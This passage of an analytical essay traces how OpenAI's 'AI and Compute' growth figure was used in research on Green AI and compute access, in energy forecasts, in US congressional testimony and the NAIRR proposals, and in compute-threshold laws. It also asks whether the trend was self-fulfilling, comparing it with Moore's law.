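Academic researchers cited the 300,000-fold rise as a warning, while chip companies used it to sell processors. The researchers argued that if leading experiments needed ten times as much computation every year, they would use ever more electricity and become too expensive for universities and eventually for companies. Later evidence most clearly supports the warning that universities would lose the ability to train leading models, while the predicted limit on progress has not arrived. Data centers use far more electricity than in 2018, although the increase is tiny compared with the growth in training compute.

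### Red AI and Green AI

In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI opened with OpenAI's figure and reprinted its chart. They called research "Red AI" if it used massive computation to improve accuracy, and "Green AI" if it got new results without more computation, and ideally with less. They objected to the carbon footprint of large experiments and to their cost, which made it hard for academics and students to take part, especially in emerging economies.

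"Green AI" attributed the growth in computing to the field's focus on accuracy. In its sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, 75 to 90 percent of those from each conference aimed mainly to improve accuracy. Small improvements could take much more computation. One image classifier used almost 35 percent more arithmetic per image than an earlier one but was only half a percentage point more accurate.

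Schwartz and colleagues summarized the cost of a result in a formula:

cost ∝ E × D × H

E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments run to find good settings. Doubling all three multiplies the total computation by eight. OpenAI's chart leaves out H for most systems, so it understates the computation used to develop them.

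Schwartz and colleagues proposed that every paper report the total number of floating-point operations behind its result, including the tuning experiments. Carbon emissions depend on the local power supply, and electricity use and running time depend on the hardware, so none of these measures allows a fair comparison between laboratories. But an operation count alone can't show how much energy a project used, because newer chips use less energy per operation. They also asked reviewers to give credit for efficiency, but they called Green AI an option rather than a mandate and said that large experiments were valuable too.

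Like Cerebras, "Green AI" applied the 300,000-fold rise to the whole field, describing it as growth in the computations "required for deep learning research". But OpenAI based the figure on a few prominent training runs, while the field's carbon footprint depends on all of its experiments.

Few researchers have adopted the reporting proposal. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search thousands of papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. The language model found the number of GPUs in only 16.5 percent of the papers. That share is probably too low, because in a sample of 312 papers the language model found the number in 116 and human readers found it in 172. Correcting for this would raise the share to about a quarter. For 46 percent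 of 140 papers that gave a number, the first author said the work had used more GPUs than reported, often for experiments left out of the paper.

### Who published more after 2012

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tested whether expensive computation was pushing some institutions out of research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019, 10 on AI and 47 on other subjects such as software engineering. They treated AlexNet's unexpected success in 2012 as a natural experiment because it transformed AI research but affected the other fields much less.

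To estimate what would have happened without AlexNet, they used a statistical technique called generalized synthetic control. It finds patterns in the non-AI conferences that tracked the AI conferences before 2012, then uses them to project the AI conferences forward. The difference between the projection and the actual number of papers is the estimated effect:

| Authors' institutions | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
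|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

The projection accounts for how large each conference became, so a lower-ranked university could fall below it while publishing more papers than before. The gains in the first two rows overlap, because a paper with authors at Google and Stanford counts once for each group. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, both gains fell by about half, and universities ranked 51 to 200 also fell below the projection.

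There is good evidence that AI conferences changed after 2012. The same method found no effect at software engineering conferences, or when Ahmed and Wahed tested 2009 as the breakthrough year instead. It is harder to show that compute caused the change, because large companies also had private data and could offer researchers much higher salaries.

Ahmed and Wahed used a series that extrapolated OpenAI's trend to every year to test whether publications rose with compute. After 2012, an increase of about 41,700 petaflop/s-days was associated with 29 more papers per conference from companies, but only four more from the top 50 universities.

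This test is weak. The series reaches 186,000 petaflop/s-days in 2019, about 100 times OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, although the record for training compute had barely risen since that system appeared. The 2019 value also makes up about 85 percent of the 20-year total, so the test mostly compares 2019 with earlier years. Anything else that grew late in the decade could produce a similar result.

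Their comparison of what each group wrote about is more convincing. At one major AI conference, companies and elite universities mentioned GPUs more often in their abstracts, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation.

### How much compute a lower error rate takes

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) warned in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that progress would become unaffordable. They began with the theoretical minimum computation needed to reduce error. In the networks they considered, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of training examples, n. Training computation is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows as n². The error falls at best as 1/√n, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples and 16 times as much computation.

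Actual systems did much worse. Thompson and colleagues studied 1,058 papers in five areas, including image classification and translation. On ImageNet, the image-recognition test that AlexNet had made famous, they estimated that:

compute ∝ (1 / error rate)^9

Halving the error rate therefore takes about 500 (2^9) times as much computation. The 95 percent interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, so the multiple could be anywhere from 128 to about 15,000. This estimate counts the operations needed to process one image. The exponent rises to about 14 when the computation used in training is measured instead, from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

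In "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" (2020), Neil Thompson and his colleagues cited OpenAI's trend and expected costs to rise at roughly the same rate as compute. They projected that cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5 to 5 percent would take 100,000 times as much computation and cost about $100 billion, which they did not expect anyone to pay. They concluded that progress along current lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable, and that further progress would require much more efficient methods.

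The projection is very sensitive to the exponent. An exponent of 14 implies a 100,000-fold increase in computation. With an exponent of nine, the same improvement would take about 1,800 times as much computation and cost roughly $2 billion, which a large company could afford.

### Cheaper results and higher spending

Two months before Thompson and colleagues' warning, OpenAI published evidence that methods were already becoming more efficient. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of well-known image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. The best network in 2019 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per pass.

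The exact number depends on how Hernandez and Brown treated AlexNet, which had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. But Hernandez and Brown found even faster improvement in translation, where the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years.

Hernandez and Brown's finding is compatible with the ninth-power estimate. Thompson and colleagues estimated how much more compute a better result takes with given methods, while Hernandez and Brown measured how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for an old result. If that compute halves every 16 months, it takes 12 years to offset the 500-fold increase needed to halve the error rate. A developer who wants to halve it sooner has to use more compute.

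Hernandez and Brown counted efficiency gains on top of the growth in compute, not as a substitute for it. They multiplied the 300,000-fold rise in compute by the 25-fold efficiency gain through 2018 and estimated that the "effective" compute available to the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold. They saw this as a reason to expect slightly faster progress in the short term.

Better methods and more spending have so far kept developers from reaching the limit that Thompson and colleagues predicted. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms now improve faster than the 1.7-fold a year that Hernandez and Brown's rate implies, but developers have also used far more compute.

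A laboratory can use an efficiency improvement to repeat last year's result for less money, but it usually benefits more from spending the same amount on a better model. Lower prices also attract new uses. Economists call this the rebound effect, or Jevons' paradox when it is strong enough to raise total consumption. The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

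If demand for AI tasks is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is the price of a task and ε measures how strongly demand responds to price, total spending is proportional to p^(1−ε). If the price falls tenfold and ε is 0.5, people buy about three times as many tasks and spend about two-thirds less. If ε is 1.5, they buy about 32 times as many and spend about three times as much. Electricity use changes in the same proportion as spending if the energy per task falls in proportion to its price.

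*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) makes a strong version of this argument, predicting that even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would probably go into longer reasoning and wider use. But the fact that consumption and efficiency rose together does not prove that efficiency gains raised consumption. Demand for AI might have grown anyway, in which case electricity use would have been even higher without the gains.

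### Electricity use since 2018

Total electricity use has risen despite large efficiency gains. US data centers used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018, or 1.9 percent of the country's electricity, and more than 200 terawatt-hours, or 4.8 percent, in 2025, according to *AI for AI* (2026), a paper on powering data centers.

This is a serious increase for electricity grids, but it is only about 2.6-fold in seven years. Over a similar period, from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the record for training compute rose about 3,100-fold. OpenAI's figure was therefore a poor guide to how fast energy use would grow. Data centers also do a lot of work unrelated to AI, and chips have become more efficient.

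The International Energy Agency (IEA) has found faster growth recently. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centers worldwide used 17 percent more electricity that year, while total electricity use rose 3 percent. Enlit, an energy trade publication, reported from the same study that AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more, although the power consumed per AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year. If these centers had used all their electricity for the same kind of task, the number of tasks would have risen about 15-fold. The actual increase could have been smaller, because some electricity went to training and people began using AI for more demanding work.

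Forecasts of AI electricity use depend heavily on whether efficiency keeps up with demand. In the baseline scenario of *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), US AI data centers use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, when they account for roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. Faster efficiency gains lower these totals substantially, and the most optimistic assumptions reduce them to levels the study calls implausible.

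### What academics can still do

Universities have largely stopped producing leading models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reported that companies made nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. It also cited a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing.

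Academics still write most of the papers on foundation models, however. Hao and colleagues attributed 4,851 papers to universities and 1,425 to companies, based on the senior author. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Only 13 percent of the papers focused on the main and most expensive stage of training a model, while nearly half studied how finished models work in use. The researchers most often used Llama, a family of models that Meta lets others download and modify. Academics can do a lot of research with little compute, but much of it depends on companies continuing to release their models.

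Hao and colleagues did not compare universities by rank, so their results cannot show whether lower-ranked ones kept falling behind, but Allen and Taufer provide some indirect evidence that they did. In the latest year of a survey of US computing departments, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. Even on shared national computers, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023.

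Academics can also do more with a small budget than many of them assume. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, found that four GPUs could reproduce a language model with a billion parameters in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, more than twice as much GPU time. But leading models require far more computation. Even four Nvidia H100s at 30 percent utilization would perform only about 2 × 10^21 operations in 18 days, roughly 1/270,000 of the estimate for Grok 4.

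Thompson later argued that such gaps might matter less over time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicted that diminishing returns would eventually leave the richest developers with little advantage in capability, even if their compute kept growing exponentially faster than everyone else's. Under the ninth-power estimate, for example, a company with 500 times a university's compute would still make about half as many errors as the university.

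The conclusion depends on how one measures capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that weaker models eventually catch up on any test with a maximum score, because the best models' scores cannot keep rising. Two models with nearly equal scores could still differ greatly on harder work that the test does not cover.

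## How did governments and their advisers use the figure?

OpenAI presented the figure to Congress within six weeks of publishing it, and Stanford University's AI Index brought it to a wider policy audience the following year. Advisers who proposed public computing for US researchers made the related argument that universities were losing access to compute, but they supported it with other evidence. Recent laws with compute thresholds use the same quantity that Amodei and Hernandez measured, although the 3.4-month doubling time does not explain where lawmakers set those thresholds.

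### Brockman's testimony to Congress

On 26 June 2018, Greg Brockman submitted written testimony to two subcommittees of the House Science Committee that cited the original figures from "AI and Compute", a 3.5-month doubling time and a 300,000-fold rise. He used them to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive sooner than commonly expected. He also wrote that compute was rapidly becoming less of a bottleneck for AI progress, partly because more than 45 start-ups that OpenAI was tracking were building AI computers. He did not discuss what such growth would cost, although OpenAI's founders had spent much of the previous year looking for billions of dollars to pay for it.

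Brockman was also more confident about the future than Amodei and Hernandez, expecting the trend to last at least five more years when they had written only of "several more years". In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he compared the growth to improving a phone battery that lasts a day. After a 300,000-fold improvement the battery would last 800 years, and after five more years of the same growth it would last 100 million years.

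His arithmetic was right. Five years of doubling every 3.5 months is about 145,000-fold growth, which turns 800 years into a little under 120 million. But when those five years ended in June 2023, the largest training run with a credible public estimate, GPT-4's, had used about 120 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's. With that growth, the battery in Brockman's comparison would have lasted about 100,000 years.

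The committee was interested but not persuaded. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, said in her opening statement that AGI was decades away. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, thought it unlikely that AGI would arrive for decades, "if at all". Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, asked Brockman why he disagreed.

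Brockman replied that people usually argued about AGI from emotion or intuition, whereas OpenAI had measured how fast compute was growing. He said only that nobody could rule out AGI arriving soon while the hardware kept improving. Persons accepted that computing power was growing exponentially but doubted the conclusion because human intelligence is hard to imitate and researchers had not agreed on what it is. The doubling time could not settle this disagreement because it showed how fast one input, compute, was growing but not how much of it AGI would need. Brockman's forecast for compute was far too high, but his warning against ruling out very fast progress has held up better than the view that there were decades to spare.

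He mainly recommended to Congress that governments start measuring progress in AI, and he offered the 300,000-fold finding as an example of the kind of study they needed. He also wanted them to lay the foundations for international coordination. He wrote that measurement was a practical place to start because each government's measurement team would want to compare methods with its counterparts abroad. He did not ask for public computers, limits on training runs or a duty to report them.

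There is little sign that the testimony changed what the committee did next. At the hearing, Comstock announced a bill directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to support AI development. But she announced it before Brockman spoke, so his remarks cannot have prompted it.

### Clark and the AI Index

Exactly a year later, Jack Clark cited the 300,000-fold figure in written testimony to the same committee. He described it as growth in the total computing resources used to develop AI systems, although OpenAI had measured only the computing used in single training runs. He was otherwise more careful than Brockman, pointing out that growth on this scale implied heavy spending, so larger economic forces could alter the trend.

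Clark told Congress that AI might progress faster than people expected, because people are bad at imagining a 300,000-fold increase. He also expected flaws in AI systems to grow as the systems used more compute, and failures that were minor in a small system to do more harm in a large one, unless researchers found smarter algorithms and developers governed themselves better.

Clark asked for the equivalent of a publicly funded weather service for AI. He wanted the government to test systems on the market for bias, disclose which ones federal agencies bought, and give universities more money for AI research. OpenAI made a similar recommendation on academic funding five months later in its addendum to "AI and Compute". Clark's monitoring proposals mostly concerned systems already in use, and he did not suggest that developers report large training runs.

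Both men were also connected to the AI Index, Stanford's annual collection of statistics on AI, which spread the figure further among policymakers than any other publication. Brockman told Congress that OpenAI was helping to develop the Index, and Clark sat on its steering committee, so the Index's use of the figure was not independent confirmation.

The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* devotes pages 65 and 66 to the analysis. It has charts for the years before and after 2012, credits OpenAI with finding the break between the two periods, and explains both methods of estimating compute. It uses OpenAI's revised numbers and states that the data covered "selected results" and the largest training runs.

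The highlights at the front of the report give the finding in two sentences, the second of which reads, "Post-2012, compute has been doubling every 3.4 months." They do not mention OpenAI or explain that the figure covers only the largest training runs, so a reader could easily take it as the growth rate for AI in general. The tense was also misleading because it implied that the doubling was continuing, when the record for training compute had barely moved in two years.

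Busy officials are more likely to read the highlights than page 65, and the short version spread further. The policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, hosted a copy of the AI Index (2019) introduction that included the highlight. The site also published Stanford HAI's announcement, *HAI Institute's latest AI Index Report*, which described the Index as a way to bring data into public discussion of AI.

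### The case for public computing

Over the next few years, US advisers also urged the government to support academic research, but they relied on studies of who was publishing.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to recommend how the country should keep its lead in AI. The "Accelerating AI Innovation" chapter of its 2021 final report (p. 444) described a "compute divide" that had opened since "the explosion of deep learning in 2012", in which large technology companies and elite universities had resources for cutting-edge research that other universities lacked. The commission's source was Ahmed and Wahed's study of conference papers. It also cited research suggesting that the available hardware influenced which questions researchers chose to study.

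As a remedy, the commission proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers and students access to computers, data and training. Congress had already created a task force to plan the resource, as the commission had recommended earlier. The commission now asked for $30 million a year to start the resource, with more money to come from private partners.

At the price that Lohn and Musser used in 2022, that $30 million budget would have rented about 67,000 petaflop/s-days of computing, enough to train GPT-3 eighteen times. But a single model on the 3.4-month trend would have needed fifteen times as much computing by the end of 2021. The commission was proposing to let many more people do ordinary AI research, which did not require matching the largest training runs.

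In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force (2022) wrote that in some areas of AI the required resources had grown so much that "only the very largest private firms can participate". In its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the task force proposed a considerably larger budget of $2.6 billion over six years. Most of this would buy computers, data and other resources in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years.

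None of the 55 endnotes in the task force's final report cites "AI and Compute". The task force cited the NSCAI's final report for its passage on unequal access, on page 2. The NSCAI had cited Ahmed and Wahed, who used an extrapolation of OpenAI's trend in one of their statistical tests. These citations connect the analysis to a $2.6 billion proposal, but the connection is weak because Ahmed and Wahed's main finding did not depend on that test.

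The task force almost certainly knew of the figure. One member, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had testified beside Brockman in 2018. Another, Oren Etzioni, ran the Allen Institute for AI and had co-written "Green AI", which opened with OpenAI's chart. The figure may well have influenced how they thought about the problem, but the task force based its budget on the recent cost of computing, researchers' current needs and the expected growth of the research community. None of these required a forecast of the largest training runs.

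A public program would have been hard to build around such a forecast. If compute doubled every 3.4 months, each two-year round of investment would have to buy about 130 times as much computing as the last to keep up. At the slower growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, it would still have to buy 25 times as much. The task force planned to spend the same amount each round, which would buy less than twice as much computing as the round before if prices kept falling at the rate Epoch AI estimates. Such a program can give thousands of researchers useful machines, but it cannot keep any of them at the frontier for long.

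| Source | Evidence about compute | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, 2018 | OpenAI's 3.5 months and 300,000-fold rise | Government measurement and international coordination |
| Clark, 2019 | OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise | A public monitoring service and more academic funding |
| AI Index, 2019 | OpenAI's 3.4 months | None attached to the figure |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Ahmed and Wahed's "compute divide" | $30 million a year for a research resource |
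| NAIRR Task Force, 2023 | The NSCAI's account of unequal access | $2.6 billion over six years |

The resource started smaller, as a public-private partnership in 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation*. The National Science Foundation, which leads it, now presents it partly as a way to train more AI researchers and teachers, and also describes it as essential to American leadership.

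In March 2023, the Future of Compute Review, an independent panel advising the UK government, recommended that the country quickly acquire about 3,000 top-end AI chips for researchers. The OECD's 2023 report, *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, warned in its summary that no country had data on its national AI computing capacity or a specific plan for it. This was close to Brockman's advice to measure first, but OpenAI had measured the compute used by single projects, while a country's capacity is the total computing power available within its borders.

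### Competition between countries

OpenAI's figure could also support an argument about national power. If the compute behind leading systems grows tenfold a year, a country slightly short of chips today could soon be unable to build such systems. Its government would have a reason to subsidize chip factories and data centers, or to stop rivals from buying chips.

American advisers mostly relied on simpler figures that, unlike OpenAI's chart, compared countries. At the 2018 hearing, Lamar Smith, the chairman of the full committee, said that by some accounts China would invest $7 billion in AI through 2030, while the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending had been $600 million in 2016. The NAIRR Task Force noted that AI journal articles from China had overtaken American ones in citations, and that China filed far more AI patent applications.

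The NSCAI began its chapter on innovation with Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite that prompted Congress to spend more on science. It recommended doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and creating a National Technology Foundation with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year. It justified this by saying that professors were leaving for industry and that demand for AI talent exceeded supply. When it explained the proposal, the commission did not connect the exponential growth in spending to the exponential growth in compute.

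China's national target was also for total computing capacity. In October 2023, six ministries set a goal of more than 300 exaflops, or 3 × 10^20 operations per second, by 2025. That was about 50 percent more than the country had at the time, which implies a doubling time of over three years. OpenAI's figure is of little use for planning a country's whole stock of computers, because that stock grows much more slowly than the computing used in the few record-setting projects behind the figure.

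### Where compute thresholds came from

Compute thresholds are the policy that most resembles "AI and Compute". These laws require extra precautions or disclosures from any developer that uses more than a certain number of operations to train a model. The number is a proxy for how dangerous the model might be. Developers can calculate it before training, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. The threshold also exempts most universities and small companies without anyone having to judge their work.

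Governments have adopted three prominent versions:

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025 and the European Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
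| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations | Publish safety information and report critical incidents, with further duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |

Under the EU rule, a model above the threshold is presumed to carry "systemic risk", but its developer can argue that it does not. SB 53, which uses compute to decide whom to regulate, also created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California.

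By one account, "AI and Compute" led to the thresholds by way of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. They argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centers are hard to hide, governments can deny people access to chips, chips and operations are countable, and only a few companies make the most advanced hardware.

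Sastry co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 addendum to "AI and Compute", and Heim worked with Sevilla on the larger dataset that later corrected the analysis's growth rate. But their paper cannot have been the source of the first two thresholds, because it was published in February 2024, nearly four months after the executive order and two months after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. It could have influenced SB 53, but that law's definition uses the same number and the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations", as the executive order. California's legislators more likely took the threshold from the order, either directly or through SB 1047, an earlier bill that set the same threshold but was vetoed by the governor in 2024.

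A more likely source of the American number is a July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI. They discussed defining the most capable models by training compute and gave 10^26 operations as an example. The executive order used the same number three months later. Officials may have taken it from the paper, but they could also have arrived at it themselves by choosing a round number somewhat above GPT-4's training compute.

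GPT-4 also helps to explain why the American and European limits differ. Its training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but only a fifth of the American one. The EU limit therefore covered the best model already on the market, while the American limit covered only the next generation, and neither choice required an estimate of how fast training compute was doubling.

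The idea of regulating computers by their power is much older than OpenAI. In the 1990s, the US government required licenses to export machines above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. In October 2022, it restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on speed and on how fast they could exchange data. These rules applied to hardware, while the newer laws apply to the total arithmetic in a training run, which is what "AI and Compute" measured.

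The analysis most plausibly contributed to the thresholds through that choice of measure. OpenAI showed that outsiders could estimate the compute behind a system from published details, and got people in AI policy used to comparing systems by that number. Later work probably mattered more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's errors fall predictably as training compute rises, which is a stronger reason to treat compute as a sign of capability than the 2018 post's fifteen data points. Sevilla and colleagues then supplied a much larger dataset for estimating how many models a given threshold would cover. Regulators could have based thresholds on that later work even if the 2018 post had never appeared.

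### Why the growth rate still matters

The faster training compute grows, the sooner a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. When compute doubles every 3.4 months, the largest training run grows tenfold in about 11 months. At the 5.2-month doubling time that Epoch AI found for the largest language models, tenfold growth takes about 17 months. A limit that covers only the largest model when a law passes will cover many ordinary models a few years later, unless someone raises it.

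If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would have reached 10^26 operations by that November, within weeks of the executive order. But the first model known to exceed that level, Grok 3, came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. If methods improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations in 2023 takes 10^25 about two years later. A fixed threshold can then miss a model as capable as those it was meant to catch, even if it covers more models overall. Lawmakers expected both thresholds to need revision. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend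 updates to its definitions every year.

Regulators have also had to decide what counts as training, as OpenAI did for AlphaGo Zero. According to the EU AI Act's introductory text, the total includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model later. Under that rule, AlphaGo Zero's total would include its self-play games, which OpenAI also counted in 2018.

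## Did publicizing the trend help to sustain it?

Publicizing the trend probably added little to the growth of training compute. It may have helped OpenAI raise money in 2019, when the company was still small, but other factors better explain the later growth. Language models kept improving as developers made them larger, ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users, and a few very rich companies were determined not to fall behind one another.

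### What the claim means

A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about what it predicts because people act on it. "AI and Compute" was self-fulfilling if training compute grew faster after May 2018, or kept growing for longer, than it would have if OpenAI had kept the analysis private.

Whether publicizing the trend helped to sustain it is a narrower question than whether the trend mattered. The growth in compute also had direct effects, producing systems such as AlphaGo Zero that impressed people who had never heard of the trend. Since 2017, OpenAI's leaders had also had private reasons to scale up, which they could have acted on without publishing anything. Publication accounts only for what people did because they read the post or something based on it, such as the AI Index.

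OpenAI may have made the trend public only a few years earlier than others would have. It worked mostly from published papers, so anyone with enough patience could have drawn a similar chart, and by 2022 Sevilla and colleagues had assembled a much larger dataset.

Even a fairly large effect would be hard to see in the data. Suppose publication brought every later record forward by m months. If compute doubles every T months, the largest run at any given date would be larger by a factor of:

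2^(m/T)

Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compute doubled about every 5.8 months, so if the post had sped up growth by six months, the largest run would be roughly twice as big. But estimates of individual runs can be wrong by a factor of three, which is about nine months of growth. A smaller effect would be indistinguishable from measurement error, even if someone knew exactly how compute would have grown without the post. Dates and documents are therefore more useful evidence than the growth curve.

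### Four ways it could have worked

Publication could have affected compute through rival laboratories, chipmakers, investors or governments, and each would leave different evidence:

| Mechanism | Evidence it would leave | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals adopt the doubling time as a target | Computing budgets that follow it, and record runs close to the trend line after 2018 | Brockman said OpenAI needed the capital to match the trend, but the record barely moved for two years |
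| Chipmakers use it to forecast demand | Chip designs or factory orders that companies began or enlarged after May 2018 | Cerebras and Intel quoted it to sell chips they were already designing |
| Investors use it to justify funding | Memos or pitches that use the rate to estimate costs or returns | OpenAI's announcement of its for-profit arm links to the post |
| Governments use it to justify public computing | Budgets that depend on the rate | The main US proposals relied on other studies |

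Only a few organizations could have treated the doubling time as a target. Garfinkel pointed out that OpenAI's data described growth only in the best-resourced projects. A university group could see from the chart that it was falling behind, but it could not increase its computing power to match.

Chipmakers have the most use for a demand forecast because they must commit money years before orders arrive. If they had expanded production to match tenfold yearly growth from 2018, AI chips should have been plentiful when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Instead, Axios' *AI infrastructure's all-out spending spree* (2025) recalled, customers scrambled for Nvidia's scarce Hopper chips. Chipmakers clearly had not built for the growth the figure implied, though the shortage doesn't show that they ignored it completely.

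Public computing is the least likely route to larger record training runs. The NAIRR Task Force proposed $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The four largest cloud companies were on course to spend about 1,600 times that annual amount in 2026. Even if the entire budget had been due to OpenAI's figure, it would hardly have changed the size of the largest training run.

Publication could also have slowed growth, because Carey and Garfinkel used OpenAI's figures to argue that a slowdown might be coming. An investor convinced by their arguments would have had a reason to invest less. Hernandez commented on a draft of Garfinkel's essay, so at least one of OpenAI's authors knew about this interpretation within months of publication.

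### How Moore's law became a target

Moore's law is the usual example of a self-fulfilling forecast in technology. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore came to see it that way, saying that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. But the law took decades to acquire that role, and publication alone was not enough.

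*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) traces the law's history. Moore's 1965 article was about cost. Processing a silicon wafer costs about the same however many components it holds, so packing more onto each chip makes each component cheaper. But past a certain point, more chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. Moore plotted the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each, found from five data points that it was doubling every year, and predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

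The prediction came true, and in 1975 Moore revised the rate to a doubling about every two years. Recalling that revision, he told Mollick, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". By his account, companies were not yet treating the forecast as a target, though it had been public for ten years and had proved accurate.

The forecast reached a wider audience in 1977, when Intel's other co-founder, Robert Noyce, wrote two popular articles on microelectronics. Noyce reused Moore's graph without explaining how Moore had chosen the points. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make, and had left out 1965 to 1968 because he could find few such chips from those years. To Noyce's readers, the graph appeared to show almost two decades of steady growth in chips generally. The highlights of the 2019 AI Index similarly omitted that OpenAI's figure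 covered only the largest training runs.

Mollick mainly credits competition from Japan for keeping the industry on pace. Memory chips become cheaper to make as output rises, so the first company to sell a new generation can cut its prices before rivals have a product. This pressure was weak while American companies dominated the market. Few of them could make any given chip, and if most of those ran into trouble, the whole generation arrived late.

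From 1976 to 1979, the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research program to catch up. The government paid a quarter of a billion dollars, or 40 percent of the cost. American companies then delayed their 64-kilobit memory chips by trying to include techniques meant for the following generation. The Japanese companies improved the designs they already had and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they controlled three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

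Mollick found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. A company that fell behind that pace lost its customers, and so did one that tried to get too far ahead of it. Mollick calls Moore's law self-fulfilling, but his evidence mainly shows that slow companies lost business to rivals, which would have happened even if no one had drawn Moore's graph. People did not begin to identify the industry's pace with Moore's law until the mid-1980s.

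Other accounts give the forecast a larger role. Disco and van der Meulen (2009) describe laboratories that planned their research around Moore's law and worked harder when they seemed likely to miss its predictions. Companies used the law to decide whether to develop products, such as compact disc players, that needed chips nobody could make yet. Governments offered subsidies to help companies keep up. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore used the law deliberately, to push his engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that nobody was paying attention in 1975, unless the deliberate use came mostly later.

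### What the roadmaps added

Intel relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, so it could not keep up the pace of Moore's law alone. According to "Driving Semiconductor Innovation," this is why Moore and his associates promoted the law so heavily and set up the industry's technology roadmaps.

The American industry held a major workshop for its roadmap in 1992. A national roadmap followed in 1994 and an international one later in the decade. Garcia (1997) explains in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* that a roadmap sets common performance targets for an industry, lists the technologies that might meet them, with milestones, and lays out a shared research path.

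Shared dates matter when a product needs many parts at once. Suppose a new generation of chips depends on ten suppliers, each with a 90 percent chance of being ready on time. If their delays are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is:

0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent

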